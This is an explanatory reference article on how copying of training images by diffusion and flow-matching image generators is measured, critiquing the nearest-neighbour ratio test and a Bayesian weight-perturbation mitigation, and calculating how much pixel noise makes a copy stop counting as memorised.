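# Does adding noise reduce memorisation? Nearest-neighbour measures and the copying of training images

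## How copying by image generators is measured

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney produce new pictures after training on large collections of existing ones. Occasionally they produce a near-copy of a training image, such as a portrait of a real person, a product photograph or a logo. Researchers attribute this to memorisation, meaning that the model has retained particular training examples as well as the general look of the collection. Such copying matters for copyright, and for privacy where the training images show people or patients. It also matters scientifically, because a program that only replays its training set has not learned to generate anything.

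Many methods meant to reduce copying add randomness to the model's weights, the prompt, the training images or the finished output. Whether they succeed depends a good deal on how one measures copying. Most measures use the distance between an output and its nearest training image, but a copy with enough added grain can be quite far from the original by this measure even though any viewer would still recognise the photograph.

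### Diffusion models, and what perfect training would give

Most of the generators in this literature are diffusion models. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) calls them "nothing more than image denoisers", which is close to a full description. Each training step takes an image from the training set, picks a noise level at random, and blends the image with Gaussian noise (a random value for every pixel, drawn from a bell curve) at that level. The blend is √a · image + √(1 − a) · noise, where a ranges from 1 (a clean image) to 0 (pure noise). The network receives the blend and predicts the noise in it. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error of the prediction, and repeats this over many blends.

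Generation starts from pure noise with no image underneath. The network still predicts the noise, the sampling program removes some of it, and the slightly cleaner result goes back into the network for the next prediction. Many such steps produce a picture. A different starting noise usually leads to a different picture. Text-to-image models work the same way, except that the network also receives a numerical encoding of the prompt at each step.

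A network that fitted its training objective perfectly would give the best possible guess, in squared error, at the clean image beneath any noisy picture. Because the objective contains no clean images except the training images, that guess is an average of them, with more weight on the likelier ones. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) and *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) both give this solution. Each training image gets a weight proportional to exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is its distance from the noisy picture (after a rescaling) and σ is the noise level.

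If two training images are at distances 2 and 3 from the noisy picture and σ = 1, the nearer one gets about 92% of the weight and the other 8%, so the guess is a blur of both. With σ = 0.5, the nearer one gets more than 99.99%. The noise level falls to zero by the end of generation, so the average collapses onto a single training image. A perfectly trained diffusion model would therefore always output a copy of a training image.

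Real models can make new pictures only because they fall short of the optimum. Gu and colleagues trained a widely used diffusion design on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 tiny training photographs in ten classes, and found no copies among 10,000 outputs. When they cut the training set to 1,000 photographs and trained ten times longer than usual, over 90% of outputs were copies. *Why Diffusion Models Don’t Memorize*, by Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, identifies an early point in training when a model begins to produce good images and a later point when it begins to copy. The second point comes later as the training set grows, roughly in proportion to its size. Researchers who want a model that copies therefore train a small one for a long time on a few hundred or a few thousand images. Much of the evidence on mitigations comes from such models.

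Flow matching is closely related to diffusion. It mixes image and noise along a straight line, t · image + (1 − t) · noise, and the network learns the direction from the noise to the image. Generation starts at a random point and follows the learned directions. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) treats the two methods together because, under certain conditions, they generate the same images from the same starting noise. A network that solved the flow matching training problem perfectly would also reproduce only training images.

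### Absolute pixel distance

Nasr and colleagues asked whether an attacker could extract private or copyrighted images from a trained model. In the language-model research they built on, a passage counts as extracted if the model outputs it word for word. Exact matching makes little sense for high-resolution images, so they instead measured the distance between two images as the square root of the mean squared difference between corresponding pixels. This distance ranges from 0 to 1, and saving an image as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. For Stable Diffusion, they set the threshold for counting an image as a copy at 0.15.

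They then generated 500 images for each of 350,000 captions from the most duplicated training pictures. From these 175 million images, they picked out cases where one caption repeatedly produced nearly the same picture, and compared those with the training set. Using the 0.15 rule, they identified 94 extracted images. When they also inspected the top 1,000 candidates by eye, the total rose to 109. The rule had therefore missed 15 of the 109 near-copies they recognised, even among unaltered outputs.

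On CIFAR-10 the rule failed in the opposite direction. Even with a threshold of 0.05, nearly all the supposed copies were blue skies and green landscapes, because any two pictures of plain blue sky are close pixel by pixel. One such output was 0.06 from its nearest training image but was not a copy. Another output was 0.07 from its nearest training image and could be recognised as a copy because almost every other training image was more than 0.2 away. Nasr and colleagues therefore divided the distance to the nearest training image by half the average distance to the 50 nearest. With that correction, they found copies of 1,280 different training images among about a million outputs.

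### The ratio test

A simpler version of the same idea has become the usual one for small datasets. It comes from *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize*, a 2023 workshop paper by Yoon, Choi and colleagues. They needed a quick way to sort outputs into copies and new images because they wanted to find out whether a diffusion model can memorise and generalise at once, a question that had little to do with copyright or privacy. They concluded that it cannot.

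The nearest-neighbour ratio test compares an output's distance to its nearest training image, d₁, with its distance to the second nearest, d₂. The output counts as memorised if d₁/d₂ is below 1/3, and a model's memorisation rate is the share of its outputs that count as memorised. Gu and colleagues adopted this cut-off, saying it agrees with human perception of memorisation. That may well be true for a trained model's ordinary outputs, but it need not be for outputs with added noise, because random noise lengthens both distances and so drives the ratio towards 1.

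Suppose a generator produces an image of a deer on grass. The nearest training image, also of a deer on grass, is at a distance of 6, and the second nearest, of a horse, is at 15 (these numbers are invented). The ratio is 6/15 = 0.4, which is above the threshold of 1/3, so the generated image does not count as memorised. It would count if its distance to the nearest training image were below 5.

Whether this deer counts as a copy depends on the details of the rule, which differ between papers. Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026), in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry*, use the original form with 1/3. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, compute their results at five cut-offs from 1/6 to 2/3. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a much looser standard,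 counting an output as memorised once the nearest training image is 1.5 times closer than the second nearest. Gegenfurtner and colleagues follow Buchanan and colleagues in comparing squared distances, and they mention 1/3 as the common cut-off for images. But a cut-off of 1/3 on squared distances is looser than 1/3 on plain distances, because it is equivalent to a plain-distance cut-off of about 0.58.

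| Rule | Largest d₁/d₂ that counts as memorised | The deer (d₁/d₂ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues: plain distances, 1/3 | 0.33 | not memorised |
| Merger and Goldt: plain distances, five cut-offs | 0.17 to 0.67 | memorised at 1/2 and 2/3 only |
| Squared distances, 1/3 | 0.58 | memorised |
| *Smoothing the Score Function*: 1.5 times closer | 0.67 | memorised |

The ratio test was still in regular use in 2026, though its users know its faults. Gegenfurtner and colleagues call the constant "somewhat arbitrary" and hope for a rule that would fit it to human perception. They also point out that distances between images tend to become alike in very high dimensions, which makes their ratios harder to interpret. The test also fails when the training set contains duplicates, as CIFAR-10 does. If the same photograph appears twice, a copy that differs from it even slightly is equally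 far from both, so the ratio is 1 and the test counts the copy as new.

### SSCD similarity

For large text-to-image models, researchers mostly measure copying with a neural network called SSCD. Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022) built it at Meta for content moderation and described it in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*. Once a moderator has ruled on an image, the platform wants to recognise every later upload of it, including screenshots and versions edited to get past the filter. SSCD turns each image into a short list of numbers. It is trained on altered versions of many images to produce similar lists for versions of the same image and dissimilar lists for different images. The alterations include crops, flips, colour changes, heavy blur, rotation, JPEG compression, and text or emoji pasted on top. Two images count as copies only if they come from the same source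 picture, so two photographs of one building from different angles do not count.

The SSCD similarity of two images is the cosine similarity of their lists of numbers, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Pizzi and colleagues suggest that the heavy blur used in training makes the network less sensitive to fine-grained noise. A speckled copy could therefore keep a high SSCD similarity to the original even when a pixel-based test misses it, though experiments would be needed to find at what level of speckle the similarity would drop.

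Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, applied SSCD to diffusion models. They compared ten image-matching networks on ten datasets, and SSCD did best on the artificial datasets they had made to imitate partial and altered copying. They then gave Stable Diffusion 9,000 captions from its training data and searched 12 million training images for the closest match to each output. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, had a similarity above 0.5, and the researchers saw a good deal of copying among them. They regarded the figure as an underestimate because the 12 million images made up less than 0.6% of the training data.

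Somepalli and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 to choose which pictures to show. They explicitly declined to define copying, because how alike two pictures must be is subjective. For a different task, counting duplicates within the training set, they required 0.95. Later work nevertheless commonly counts anything above 0.5 as a copy.

*Towards Memorization-Free Diffusion Models* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2024) describes how researchers by then used different measures for different datasets. They used SSCD for models trained on LAION, the huge web collection behind Stable Diffusion, where copies often shift, crop or recombine their sources. They used the relative pixel distance of Nasr and colleagues for CIFAR-10, where images are small and uniform and copies line up with their originals.

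All these measures rely on a threshold, but a threshold doesn't show how often outputs would cross it by chance. Majhi and Bagchi (2026) object in *The Null Is the Hard Part* that memorisation rates therefore come with no error bar. Their own threshold adapts to the data. They measure the distance from each real image to its nearest neighbour, and count an output as a copy if its distance from a training image is no more than a quarter of the median. They still measure distance in pixels, and they apply the same cut-off to the whole dataset, including images as different as blue skies and cars.

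### Image content and general concepts

Critics of a mitigation sometimes object that the model "still copies the concept". They may mean the content of one training image, such as a particular deer in a particular pose against a particular background, or a general concept that many training images share, such as deer, a film character or a painter's style. A model's makers want it to learn to draw deer from its deer photographs as a group, but a model that reproduces that particular deer has memorised one photograph.

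Published work does not always distinguish copying a particular image from sharing its concept or style. Gegenfurtner and colleagues write that noise from their method should ideally "change the image concept", which could mean that the output should show a different deer or no deer at all. Only the first reading concerns whether the model has memorised a photograph. Somepalli and colleagues define replication as the reappearance of an object from a training image, identical apart from minor edits, and explicitly exclude style. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless describe that work as mainly about "style copying". The confusion is understandable, since Somepalli and colleagues also report outputs that imitate a painter's style without reproducing a painting. Their definition, however, concerns image content, and it includes outputs that copy only a sofa or a background.

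Nasr and colleagues give a clear example of a model reproducing a general concept without copying a particular image. Asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion produced a recognisable one, but every training image was more than 0.3 away in pixel distance, twice the threshold for a copy, so it did not count as memorised under their definition. They add that the ability to make new pictures of a recognisable person can still harm that person's privacy. But it would be a mistake to count the portrait as a failure of a method meant to stop the copying of photographs.

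### What "reducing memorisation" can mean

When a paper reports that a method reduces memorisation, it usually means that fewer outputs had a ratio below 1/3, or an SSCD similarity above 0.5. This score is convenient to report because a computer can calculate it for thousands of outputs. The score falls if the model stops producing copies, but it also falls if the copies change just enough to miss the threshold.

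A photographer who finds her picture in a model's output cares instead about whether people can recognise it. Measuring this requires people to compare outputs with training images, which is slow, and they may disagree. The gap between 94 and 109 images in the Stable Diffusion study shows that distance scores and human judgements of likeness can differ even without added noise. They can differ more when noise is added, because a person recognises a deer by its outline and pose, while a pixel distance includes the noise in every pixel.

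A reduction in memorisation can also mean that the model stores less of its training data. Somepalli and colleagues note that a model may memorise data without ever spontaneously generating it. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021), which studies an older family of generators, proposes a score for memorisation of a single training example. The score measures how much the probability the model gives to images like that example depends on the example being in the training set. The paper argues that nearest-neighbour tests can detect wholesale copying but give a poor account of any individual image, because they only show how close the outputs are to training images.

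Nasr and colleagues found signs that diffusion models retain information about many more training images than they reproduce. They trained models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and used a model's error in denoising an image to guess whether that image had been in its half. They could identify about 70% of the training images while wrongly flagging only 1% of the held-out images. The copies they had extracted came to 2.5% of the dataset. A faint statistical trace is enough to show that an image was in the training set but far too little to redraw it, so the models did not necessarily store 70% of their training images.

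Verma and colleagues come closer to showing stored images. They used a model trained on 4,096 small photographs of faces, whose ordinary outputs had a memorisation rate of 0.1%. They repeatedly added some noise to each output and had the model remove it. After 500 rounds, more than 30% of the results counted as memorised under the same ratio test. The technique also recovered training images from an earlier version of the model, whose ordinary outputs contained no copies. They call this latent memorisation.

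The same weights produced memorisation rates of 0.1% and 30%, so the rate depends on how images are sampled as well as on the model. A mitigation that changes only the sampling can therefore lower the rate without removing any stored photograph from the model. Adding noise to the finished output is the clearest example, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Adding noise to the weights or the training data might reduce what the model stores, but a lower rate alone cannot establish that it has.

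## Random changes to the weights of a model trained on 1,000 photographs

In a 2025 workshop poster, Gegenfurtner and colleagues asked whether uncertainty about a model's weights could reduce memorisation, and answered "Yes!" In a longer paper in February 2026, they applied the idea to a diffusion model that produced copies about nine times in ten. The memorisation rate fell, but they note that the new outputs look like the same photographs with noise on top.

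Real models make new pictures only because they miss the training optimum, so pushing an overtrained model slightly away from it might make it produce new pictures too. The method would also work on a finished model, without more data or further training.

### How the method changes the weights

Ordinary training first produces one set of weights, θ*, at which the training loss (the network's average prediction error) is close to its lowest. Many neighbouring sets of weights have almost the same loss. In Bayesian statistics, each is plausible to the extent that it fits the data. Gegenfurtner and colleagues therefore then draw new weights at random from the region around θ*, and each draw gives a slightly different generator.

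The next step is to estimate how sharply the loss curves upwards in each direction, using the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives. The Laplace approximation, a standard tool, then draws the weight changes from a bell curve whose variance in each direction is one divided by the curvature, so the changes are larger where the loss is flatter. Suppose a model had just two weights and its loss rose by 50a² + ½b² when they changed by a and b. The curvature would be 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second, so a typical change would be 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second. Either change alone would raise the loss by ½.

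Researchers had drawn random weights for diffusion models before, but for a different purpose. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) used five random sets of weights to estimate how uncertain a model is about an image. Only the last layer, which held less than 1% of the parameters, varied between sets. The images with the highest uncertainty had many visible artefacts.

The simplest way to apply a drawn change v is to add it, giving θ* + v, which moves the weights in a straight line. But the bell curve reflects the loss's curvature only at θ*, and further out the loss may climb steeply in a direction that looked flat at θ*. A long straight step can therefore end at weights that generate rubbish.

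The curved version, which gives the paper the word "Riemannian" in its title, treats the loss as the height of a landscape above the space of weights. The drawn change sets the initial direction and speed. From there the path follows the surface as straight as the surface allows, like a taut string laid over a hill. Its acceleration is

−[(uᵀHu) / (1 + |∇L|²)] ∇L,

where u is the current velocity, H is the Hessian and ∇L is the slope of the loss. The term uᵀHu is large when the path is heading into a region where the loss curves sharply upwards, and the minus sign then bends the path back downhill.

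Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that the curved path never ends further from θ* than the straight one. Both paths are the same length, but some of the curved path's length goes into climbing, just as a walker who covers a kilometre of steep ground moves less than a kilometre on the map. So when the two versions start from the same draw, the straight one changes the weights at least as much. This difference in size could explain part of any difference between their results.

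The last step is to generate images with the new weights from the same starting noise as before, so that each new image can be compared with the one the original weights produced.

### A theorem about the label

To explain why such changes reduce memorisation, the paper gives a theorem about an output that moves straight from its nearest training point towards the second nearest. The theorem uses the ratio test on squared distances, with a cut-off of 1/3.

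Suppose the two training points are at 0 and 3 and the output is at 0.5. The squared distances are 0.25 and 6.25, so their ratio is 0.04 and the output counts as memorised. If the output moves to 1.0, the squared distances are 1 and 4, the ratio is 0.25, and it still counts as memorised. At 1.2 they are 1.44 and 3.24, the ratio is 0.44, and it no longer does. It counts as memorised again once it gets close enough to the training point at 3. Shifting the output from 0.5 towards 3 therefore removes the label "memorised" only if the shift is between about 0.60 and 1.40.

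An output that starts at 1.0 needs a shift of 0.10 to stop counting as memorised, while one that starts at 0.05 needs a shift of about 1.05. Gegenfurtner and colleagues conclude that small random changes mostly affect outputs that only just count as memorised, and that clear copies tend to stay copies. They add that the theorem's assumptions are too strong for it to predict actual rates.

The theorem proves only that the label changes, which does not mean the content has changed much. If 0 and 3 represent two photographs, the points between them are blends of the two, and the label disappears when the blend is about 63% the first photograph and 37% the second. Most people would still recognise the first photograph in that blend. Random pixel noise hardly moves an output towards the second photograph. The theorem does not cover this case, which needs a separate calculation for images with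 many pixels.

### Experiments in one and two dimensions

The researchers first tried the method on single numbers instead of images. They wanted the model to generate numbers from two bell curves, centred on −1.5 and 1.5, each with a variance of 0.1. The training set contained only the two centres, and a flow matching model trained on it learned to output only those two numbers. The researchers then drew 1,000 sets of weights with each version of the method and generated 1,000 numbers from each set.

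Both versions reduced memorisation at every cut-off the researchers tried. The straight version reduced it more, but its outputs matched the two bell curves less well. When they followed a single starting point through all 1,000 generators, the straight version scattered the results more widely and moved their average away from the original output. The curved version usually stayed closer to the original. In a similar experiment in two dimensions, they trained a model to memorise six points and then pushed its weights further and further in the direction of steepest loss. The straight version soon produced points where the target distribution has almost none. The curved version also drifted away from the target, but much less.

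This supports the claim that the curved path does less damage. It is weaker evidence that the method turns copying into generalisation, because in the one-dimensional case the right answer is the training points plus some random jitter. A model that always outputs 1.5 improves if its outputs start to vary around 1.5 by the right amount. But photographs differ in what they show, and adding random jitter to the pixels of one photograph does not produce another that a camera could have taken.

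The experiment also shows how much the test depends on the training set. With training points 3 apart, a number between them counts as memorised at the usual cut-off if it is within about 1.1 of either one. Numbers drawn from the true bell curves are rarely that far from the centre of their curve, so nearly all of them would count as memorised too. The researchers plotted the rate over a range of cut-offs and included the true distribution for comparison, to avoid reading too much into any single cut-off.

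### The CIFAR-10 experiment

For their image experiments, Gegenfurtner and colleagues needed a model that copied its training images. A model trained on all of CIFAR-10 showed no memorisation, so they trained a new diffusion model on 1,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 photographs for up to 5,000 passes. They saved a version every 50 passes and kept the one with the best score on a standard measure of image quality and variety.

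Computing the curvature for every weight in such a network would take too much memory, so they changed only the first layer. They estimated its Hessian from a batch of 64 training photographs and discarded every direction with zero or negative estimated curvature, because the bell curve requires positive values. They found a few directions with very high curvature and many in which the loss was almost flat. They then drew ten random changes and generated 100 images with each.

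The usual ratio test fails on CIFAR-10 because the dataset contains duplicates, so the researchers compared the nearest training image with the ten next closest and kept the cut-off of 1/3. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* recommends the more direct remedy of removing duplicates before training.

About 90% of the original model's outputs counted as memorised. Both versions of the method lowered this rate. As the researchers increased the strength of the changes, the curved version lowered it more than the straight one.

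The researchers had not expected the curved version to reduce memorisation more, since the straight version had done so in one dimension. The result is also surprising given the theorem that the curved path ends no further from the original weights. Their explanation is that the result depends on the program that calculates the curved path. Programs that take steps of a fixed size led to weights that generated "psychedelic noise images", and only a program that adjusted its step size gave usable results. Even then, some large changes took so long to compute that the researchers left them out. Some of the curved version's advantage may therefore come from numerical error, which would add more noise.

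In the sample images, the original weights produce obvious copies, while the changed weights produce noisier images from the same starting noise. The researchers write that the curved version's lower memorisation rate "seems to only be due to added noise on the pixels". They call noisier images "exactly a valid way to reduce memorisation according to its definition", but add that "one might however argue that the image concepts are still memorised".

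Clear copies mostly remained copies in content, as the theorem had suggested. The rate fell because noise moved them across the threshold without bringing them closer to any other photograph. The sample is also small, with ten changes to one layer of one model and the curvature taken from one batch. Because the 1,000 images come from only ten altered generators, they give little evidence of how much the effect would vary with other draws. The researchers present the experiment as a proof of concept.

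### The same deer from three starting points

Gegenfurtner and colleagues also changed the first layer's weights in one chosen direction at a time. Along the flattest direction they examined, the outputs were identical or very similar to the originals. Along the steepest direction, the outputs were very different from the originals but similar to each other, with three different starting noises all producing the same deer.

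They describe the altered model as a sink, meaning every nearby path leads to one dominant image. They leave the question of how to avoid this for future work. When they moved the weights gradually in the steepest direction, the straight path ended in meaningless images, while the curved one kept image quality high.

A change of weights can therefore replace one picture with another, which pixel noise cannot do. But this change did so by destroying the variety of the outputs, which a memorisation rate does not measure. A model that always drew the deer would have a rate of 100% if the deer was a training photograph, and zero if it was far enough from every training photograph. The meaningless images from the straight path could also lower the rate.

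*Generative Modeling of Weights* (2025) examines generators that output the weights of neural networks instead of pictures, and it uses the distance from each output to the nearest training example as a simple measure of novelty. It cautions that a large distance may also mean that the generated weights are poor. It tested adjustments that included adding Gaussian noise to the training weights, but none made the outputs substantially more novel without making them worse. For image models, a falling memorisation rate likewise means little unless image quality is also measured.

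### Is a noisier copy a reduction in memorisation?

The result is defensible on the test's own terms. The researchers used a published definition with its usual cut-off, changed the weights, and counted fewer memorised outputs. Other papers report their results in the same way, and it would be unfair to reject the definition only when the result looks odd. Noise can also remove information permanently. An output with enough noise no longer shows a face or a licence plate, which gives the person in the photograph some protection, whether or not this counts as reduced memorisation.

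The opposing view is that the ratio is only a substitute for judging whether an output reproduces a particular photograph. Yoon and colleagues devised it for the ordinary outputs of trained models, which are seldom clean copies with random noise added. On this view, it makes little sense to trust the ratio when a method adds such noise.

The second view seems right for this experiment, because the researchers could still see the training photographs in the images even though the score had fallen. Noise strong enough to hide the photographs would have protected them, but it would also have ruined the generated images.

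Gegenfurtner and colleagues doubt that the altered model stores less. They argue that a model that has memorised its training data can recreate it, and that every variation on that model can too, with some new features added. They also suspect that the original model had settled into weights that the curved paths could not easily leave. The claim about every variation is too strong as a general rule, because a large enough change to the weights would destroy everything the model had learned. It is plausible for modest changes to a single layer, but showing it would require a test designed to recover the photographs from the altered model.

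The distinction matters to people whose work is in the training set. In a statement on the method's possible effects, the researchers say that reducing memorisation may look like an attractive way to avoid copyright infringement, but that it also makes the process less transparent, which makes it harder for independent artists to prove a violation. Pixel noise could do this by hiding a copy from an automated search based on pixel distance, even though an artist who came across the picture would recognise it at once.

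### Other measures, and changes with some structure

Gegenfurtner and colleagues mainly criticise the ratio test for using plain pixel distance, which ignores how real images vary, so two pictures with the same meaning can be far apart. As alternatives, they mention comparing images with a neural network, as SSCD does, or placing them in a curved space that suits hierarchies such as cats and dogs within animals.

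*Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* reports trouble with pixel distances on the same dataset, CIFAR-10. Its version of the ratio gave indistinguishable values for the different models compared. A further check on pixel distances was also not enough alone, because many outputs that were not copies lay close to several training images, like the blue skies that Nasr and colleagues' first rule wrongly counted as copies.

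The paper on random weights also considers a geometric measure from *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025). It counts the independent ways an image can vary slightly. A real photograph of a deer, for example, could vary in the animal's pose, the light or the camera's position. The photograph counts as memorised if the model's outputs around it vary in fewer ways than real images do. If the model always outputs exactly the same deer, the count for its outputs there is zero.

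Gegenfurtner and colleagues expect their method to help on this measure too, because changing the endpoint lets the outputs vary in more ways. But random speckle also adds ways to vary, one for every pixel that can change independently. A measure based only on how many ways the outputs vary could therefore pass a noisy copy, as the ratio test does. To exclude such copies, the measure would also have to test whether the added variation is of the kind found in real photographs.

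The researchers would like a method that makes structured changes, such as, in their examples, a different time of day, background, or shape for the pictured object. These examples clarify their remark that noise should ideally "change the image concept". They mean that the output should differ from the particular photograph, though it can still show a deer.

Even so, some of these changes would leave a copy by other definitions, and only a new shape or pose would clearly make a different deer. Pizzi and colleagues trained SSCD to recognise a photograph after its colours have changed, so a deer photographed at noon and re-tinted as dusk could still match. Somepalli and colleagues look for copied objects as well as whole images, so an identical deer against a new background would count as replication.

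A method like this would have to keep its outputs realistic while changing them, and the current one has no such constraint. Jacobsen's online list of papers, *publications*, summarises a 2026 study by some of the same researchers on a related problem, adding noise to a network's inputs during training. The noise moves each input along the lower-dimensional surface on which the data lie, rather than in every direction. This improved generalisation when the surface was highly curved, and did at least as well as training without noise on simpler surfaces. The summary does not concern copying by image generators, but it shows one way to make random changes follow the structure of data.

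### A change of weights that does track the photographs

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Background Gradients Shape Memorization in Flow Matching*, measured how particular photographs change a model's weights. They trained pairs of flow matching models on CIFAR-10 images. Both models in a pair started from the same weights and received the same training data and random inputs, but one also trained on ten extra photographs, one from each class. The difference between their final weights was therefore the effect of those ten photographs.

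They then added half, all, or one and a half times this difference to the model that had never seen the ten photographs, with no further training. For comparison, they added a random change of the same size as the full difference. They counted an output as a copy if its nearest reference image was one of the ten and the distance was below a threshold set with held-out images. They also measured how much each change improved the model's predictions on the ten photographs, beyond any improvement on similar photographs it had not trained on.

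| Change added to the model that never saw the ten photographs | Outputs counted as copies of them | Extra improvement on them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33% | 0 |
| Half the difference | 1.30% | 0.071 |
| The full difference | 2.52% | 0.128 |
| One and a half times the difference | 3.71% | 0.172 |
| Random change, same size as the full difference | 0.38% | 0.004 |

The 0.33% in the first row is a false-alarm rate, since that model had not trained on the photographs. Apparent copies of the similar, untrained photographs stayed at about 0.3% throughout. Yin and colleagues also measure copying by pixel distance, but here a second measure, the model's special advantage on the ten photographs, supports the first. Halving the full difference nearly halves both the copying and this advantage, so the change does reduce what the model has retained.

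The random change had almost no effect on either measure. Yin and colleagues added it to a model that had not memorised the photographs, so their result shows that a random change does not create copying but leaves open whether one could remove it. It would probably be a poor way to do so, because in a model with a million weights, a random change typically has only about a thousandth of its length along any one chosen direction, and would barely reverse the change that the photographs had made. The draws of Gegenfurtner and colleagues are not uniformly random, since they are more likely to lie along flat directions, but their method does not target the memorised photographs either.

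Finding the right direction required a second model, trained in the same way but without the ten photographs. Anyone who had that model could avoid copying the photographs by using it instead.

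## How much noise turns a copy into a non-copy

The theorem of Gegenfurtner and colleagues does not cover random pixel noise, so this reference uses its own calculation, given below, to find how much noise must be added to a perfect copy of a training image before the copy counts as new under the ratio test.

### The calculation

An image is a list of d numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, so d is 3,072. Suppose each number runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), and we add an independent random value to each, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s.

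The squared distance from the noisy copy to its source is the sum of the d squared noise values. Each is s² on average, so the sum is about s²d and the distance is about s√d. With thousands of values the variations largely cancel, and in CIFAR-10 the distance is usually within about 1% of s√d.

The next training image lies at some distance D from the source, which is the source's spacing. If e is the noise and u is the difference between the two photographs, the squared distance from the noisy copy to the second photograph is

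|e − u|² = |e|² − 2e·u + |u|² ≈ s²d + D².

The middle term is zero on average and typically about 2sD in size, because the noise has a component of only about s along any one line. With s = 0.1 and D = 10, the middle term is about 2, while the other two terms add up to 131. The noise is almost at right angles to the line between the photographs, so Pythagoras's theorem gives the distance approximately.

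Let c be the cut-off on squared distances. The noisy copy counts as memorised as long as s²d is no more than c(s²d + D²). It therefore passes as new once

s²d > cD²/(1 − c).

### Two rules called 1/3

Gu and colleagues apply a cut-off of 1/3 to plain distances, which corresponds to c = 1/9 in this formula. Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026) do the same in *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*. Buchanan and colleagues compare squared distances but use c = 1/9 in their experiments, which gives the same results. Gegenfurtner and colleagues apply 1/3 to squared distances, so their c is 1/3.

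With c = 1/9, the noise must be longer than D/√8, or 0.35D. With c = 1/3, it must be longer than D/√2, or 0.71D, which is exactly twice as long. The same noisy picture can therefore count as a copy in one paper and not in another, even if both report using "1/3", because one may apply it to distances and the other to squared distances.

The table gives the noise needed on CIFAR-10 if D is 10. The last column converts s to the 255 grey levels of an ordinary image file. The D/4 row is modelled on Majhi and Bagchi's rule, which uses a quarter of the median spacing.

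| Rule for counting a copy | Length of noise that defeats it | s | Grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ratio below 1/6 | 0.17D | 0.030 | 8 |
| Within D/4 of a training image | 0.25D | 0.045 | 12 |
| Distance ratio below 1/3 (c = 1/9) | 0.35D | 0.064 | 16 |
| Squared-distance ratio below 1/3 (c = 1/3) | 0.71D | 0.128 | 33 |
| Distance ratio below 2/3 | 0.89D | 0.161 | 41 |

As noise increases, copies abruptly stop counting as memorised. For a photograph with D = 10 and c = 1/9, nearly every noisy copy still counts as memorised at s = 0.06 and almost none does at s = 0.07, a difference of less than three grey levels.

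### How far apart training photographs are

The value of 10 for D was an assumption, but it can be checked against two studies of a different problem, reconstructing an image classifier's training images from its weights. To judge whether a reconstruction was close enough, both studies measured how far a typical image lies from its nearest neighbour.

*Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime* (Maciazek and Allison, 2025) reports an average squared difference of 0.1284 per pixel value on CIFAR-10. Its pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so the figure on a 0–1 scale is a quarter of that, or 0.0321. Multiplying by 3,072 and taking the square root gives D = 9.9. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) reports an average of 0.0291 for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. If its pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as the similarity to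 0.0321 suggests, D is 9.5. The two 1/3 rules then fail at about 15 or 16 grey levels and at 31 or 32.

The number of pixels cancels out, so the noise needed to turn a copy into a non-copy depends on the typical difference per pixel value between a photograph and its nearest neighbour. That difference is about 46 grey levels in Maciazek and Allison's CIFAR-10 data, and noise of 35% or 71% of it is enough. By their figures for two other datasets, the noise needed is 16 or 31 grey levels for photographs of faces, and 12 or 24 for handwritten digits.

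A reconstruction that researchers regard as successful can still fail the ratio test. The standard attack in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* had an average squared error of 0.0049 on CIFAR-10, far below the 0.0291 that separates neighbouring photographs. If an error of that size were in a random direction, the ratio of squared distances would be 0.0049/(0.0049 + 0.0291), or 0.14. This is above the 1/9 threshold, so the reconstruction would count as new. The paper calls its own distance threshold conservative and says that faithful reconstructions can lie further away.

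Spacing varies a good deal around the average. In *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Merger and Goldt found that CIFAR-10's aeroplanes and ships lie closer to one another than its cars and trucks do, probably because many have plain blue backgrounds. A photograph with D = 4 needs only 6.5 grey levels of noise to pass the stricter 1/3 rule. Spacing also grows when the training set shrinks, so a model trained on 1,000 photographs would need somewhat more noise than these figures suggest.

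If a model outputs exact copies of all its training images equally often, and noise is then added, its memorisation rate under the stricter rule is the share of training images whose spacing is more than 2.8 times the length of the noise. As the noise increases, the rate falls along a curve that depends only on how the training images are spaced.

This may affect one of Merger and Goldt's results. They found that generated images count as memorised more often where training images are isolated, and explain this by the lack of nearby examples for the model to combine. But if every copy had the same small error, copies of isolated photographs would have lower ratios anyway, because the second-nearest training image is further away. Merger and Goldt also measured held-out images and found almost no such trend. This shows that the trend does not arise for ordinary new pictures, but not how much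 of it would arise for slightly imperfect copies.

### What a viewer sees

At 16 grey levels of noise, a photograph looks grainy, most noticeably in flat areas such as sky. At 33, the grain is heavy, as in a picture taken in very poor light, but the main shapes and colours are still visible.

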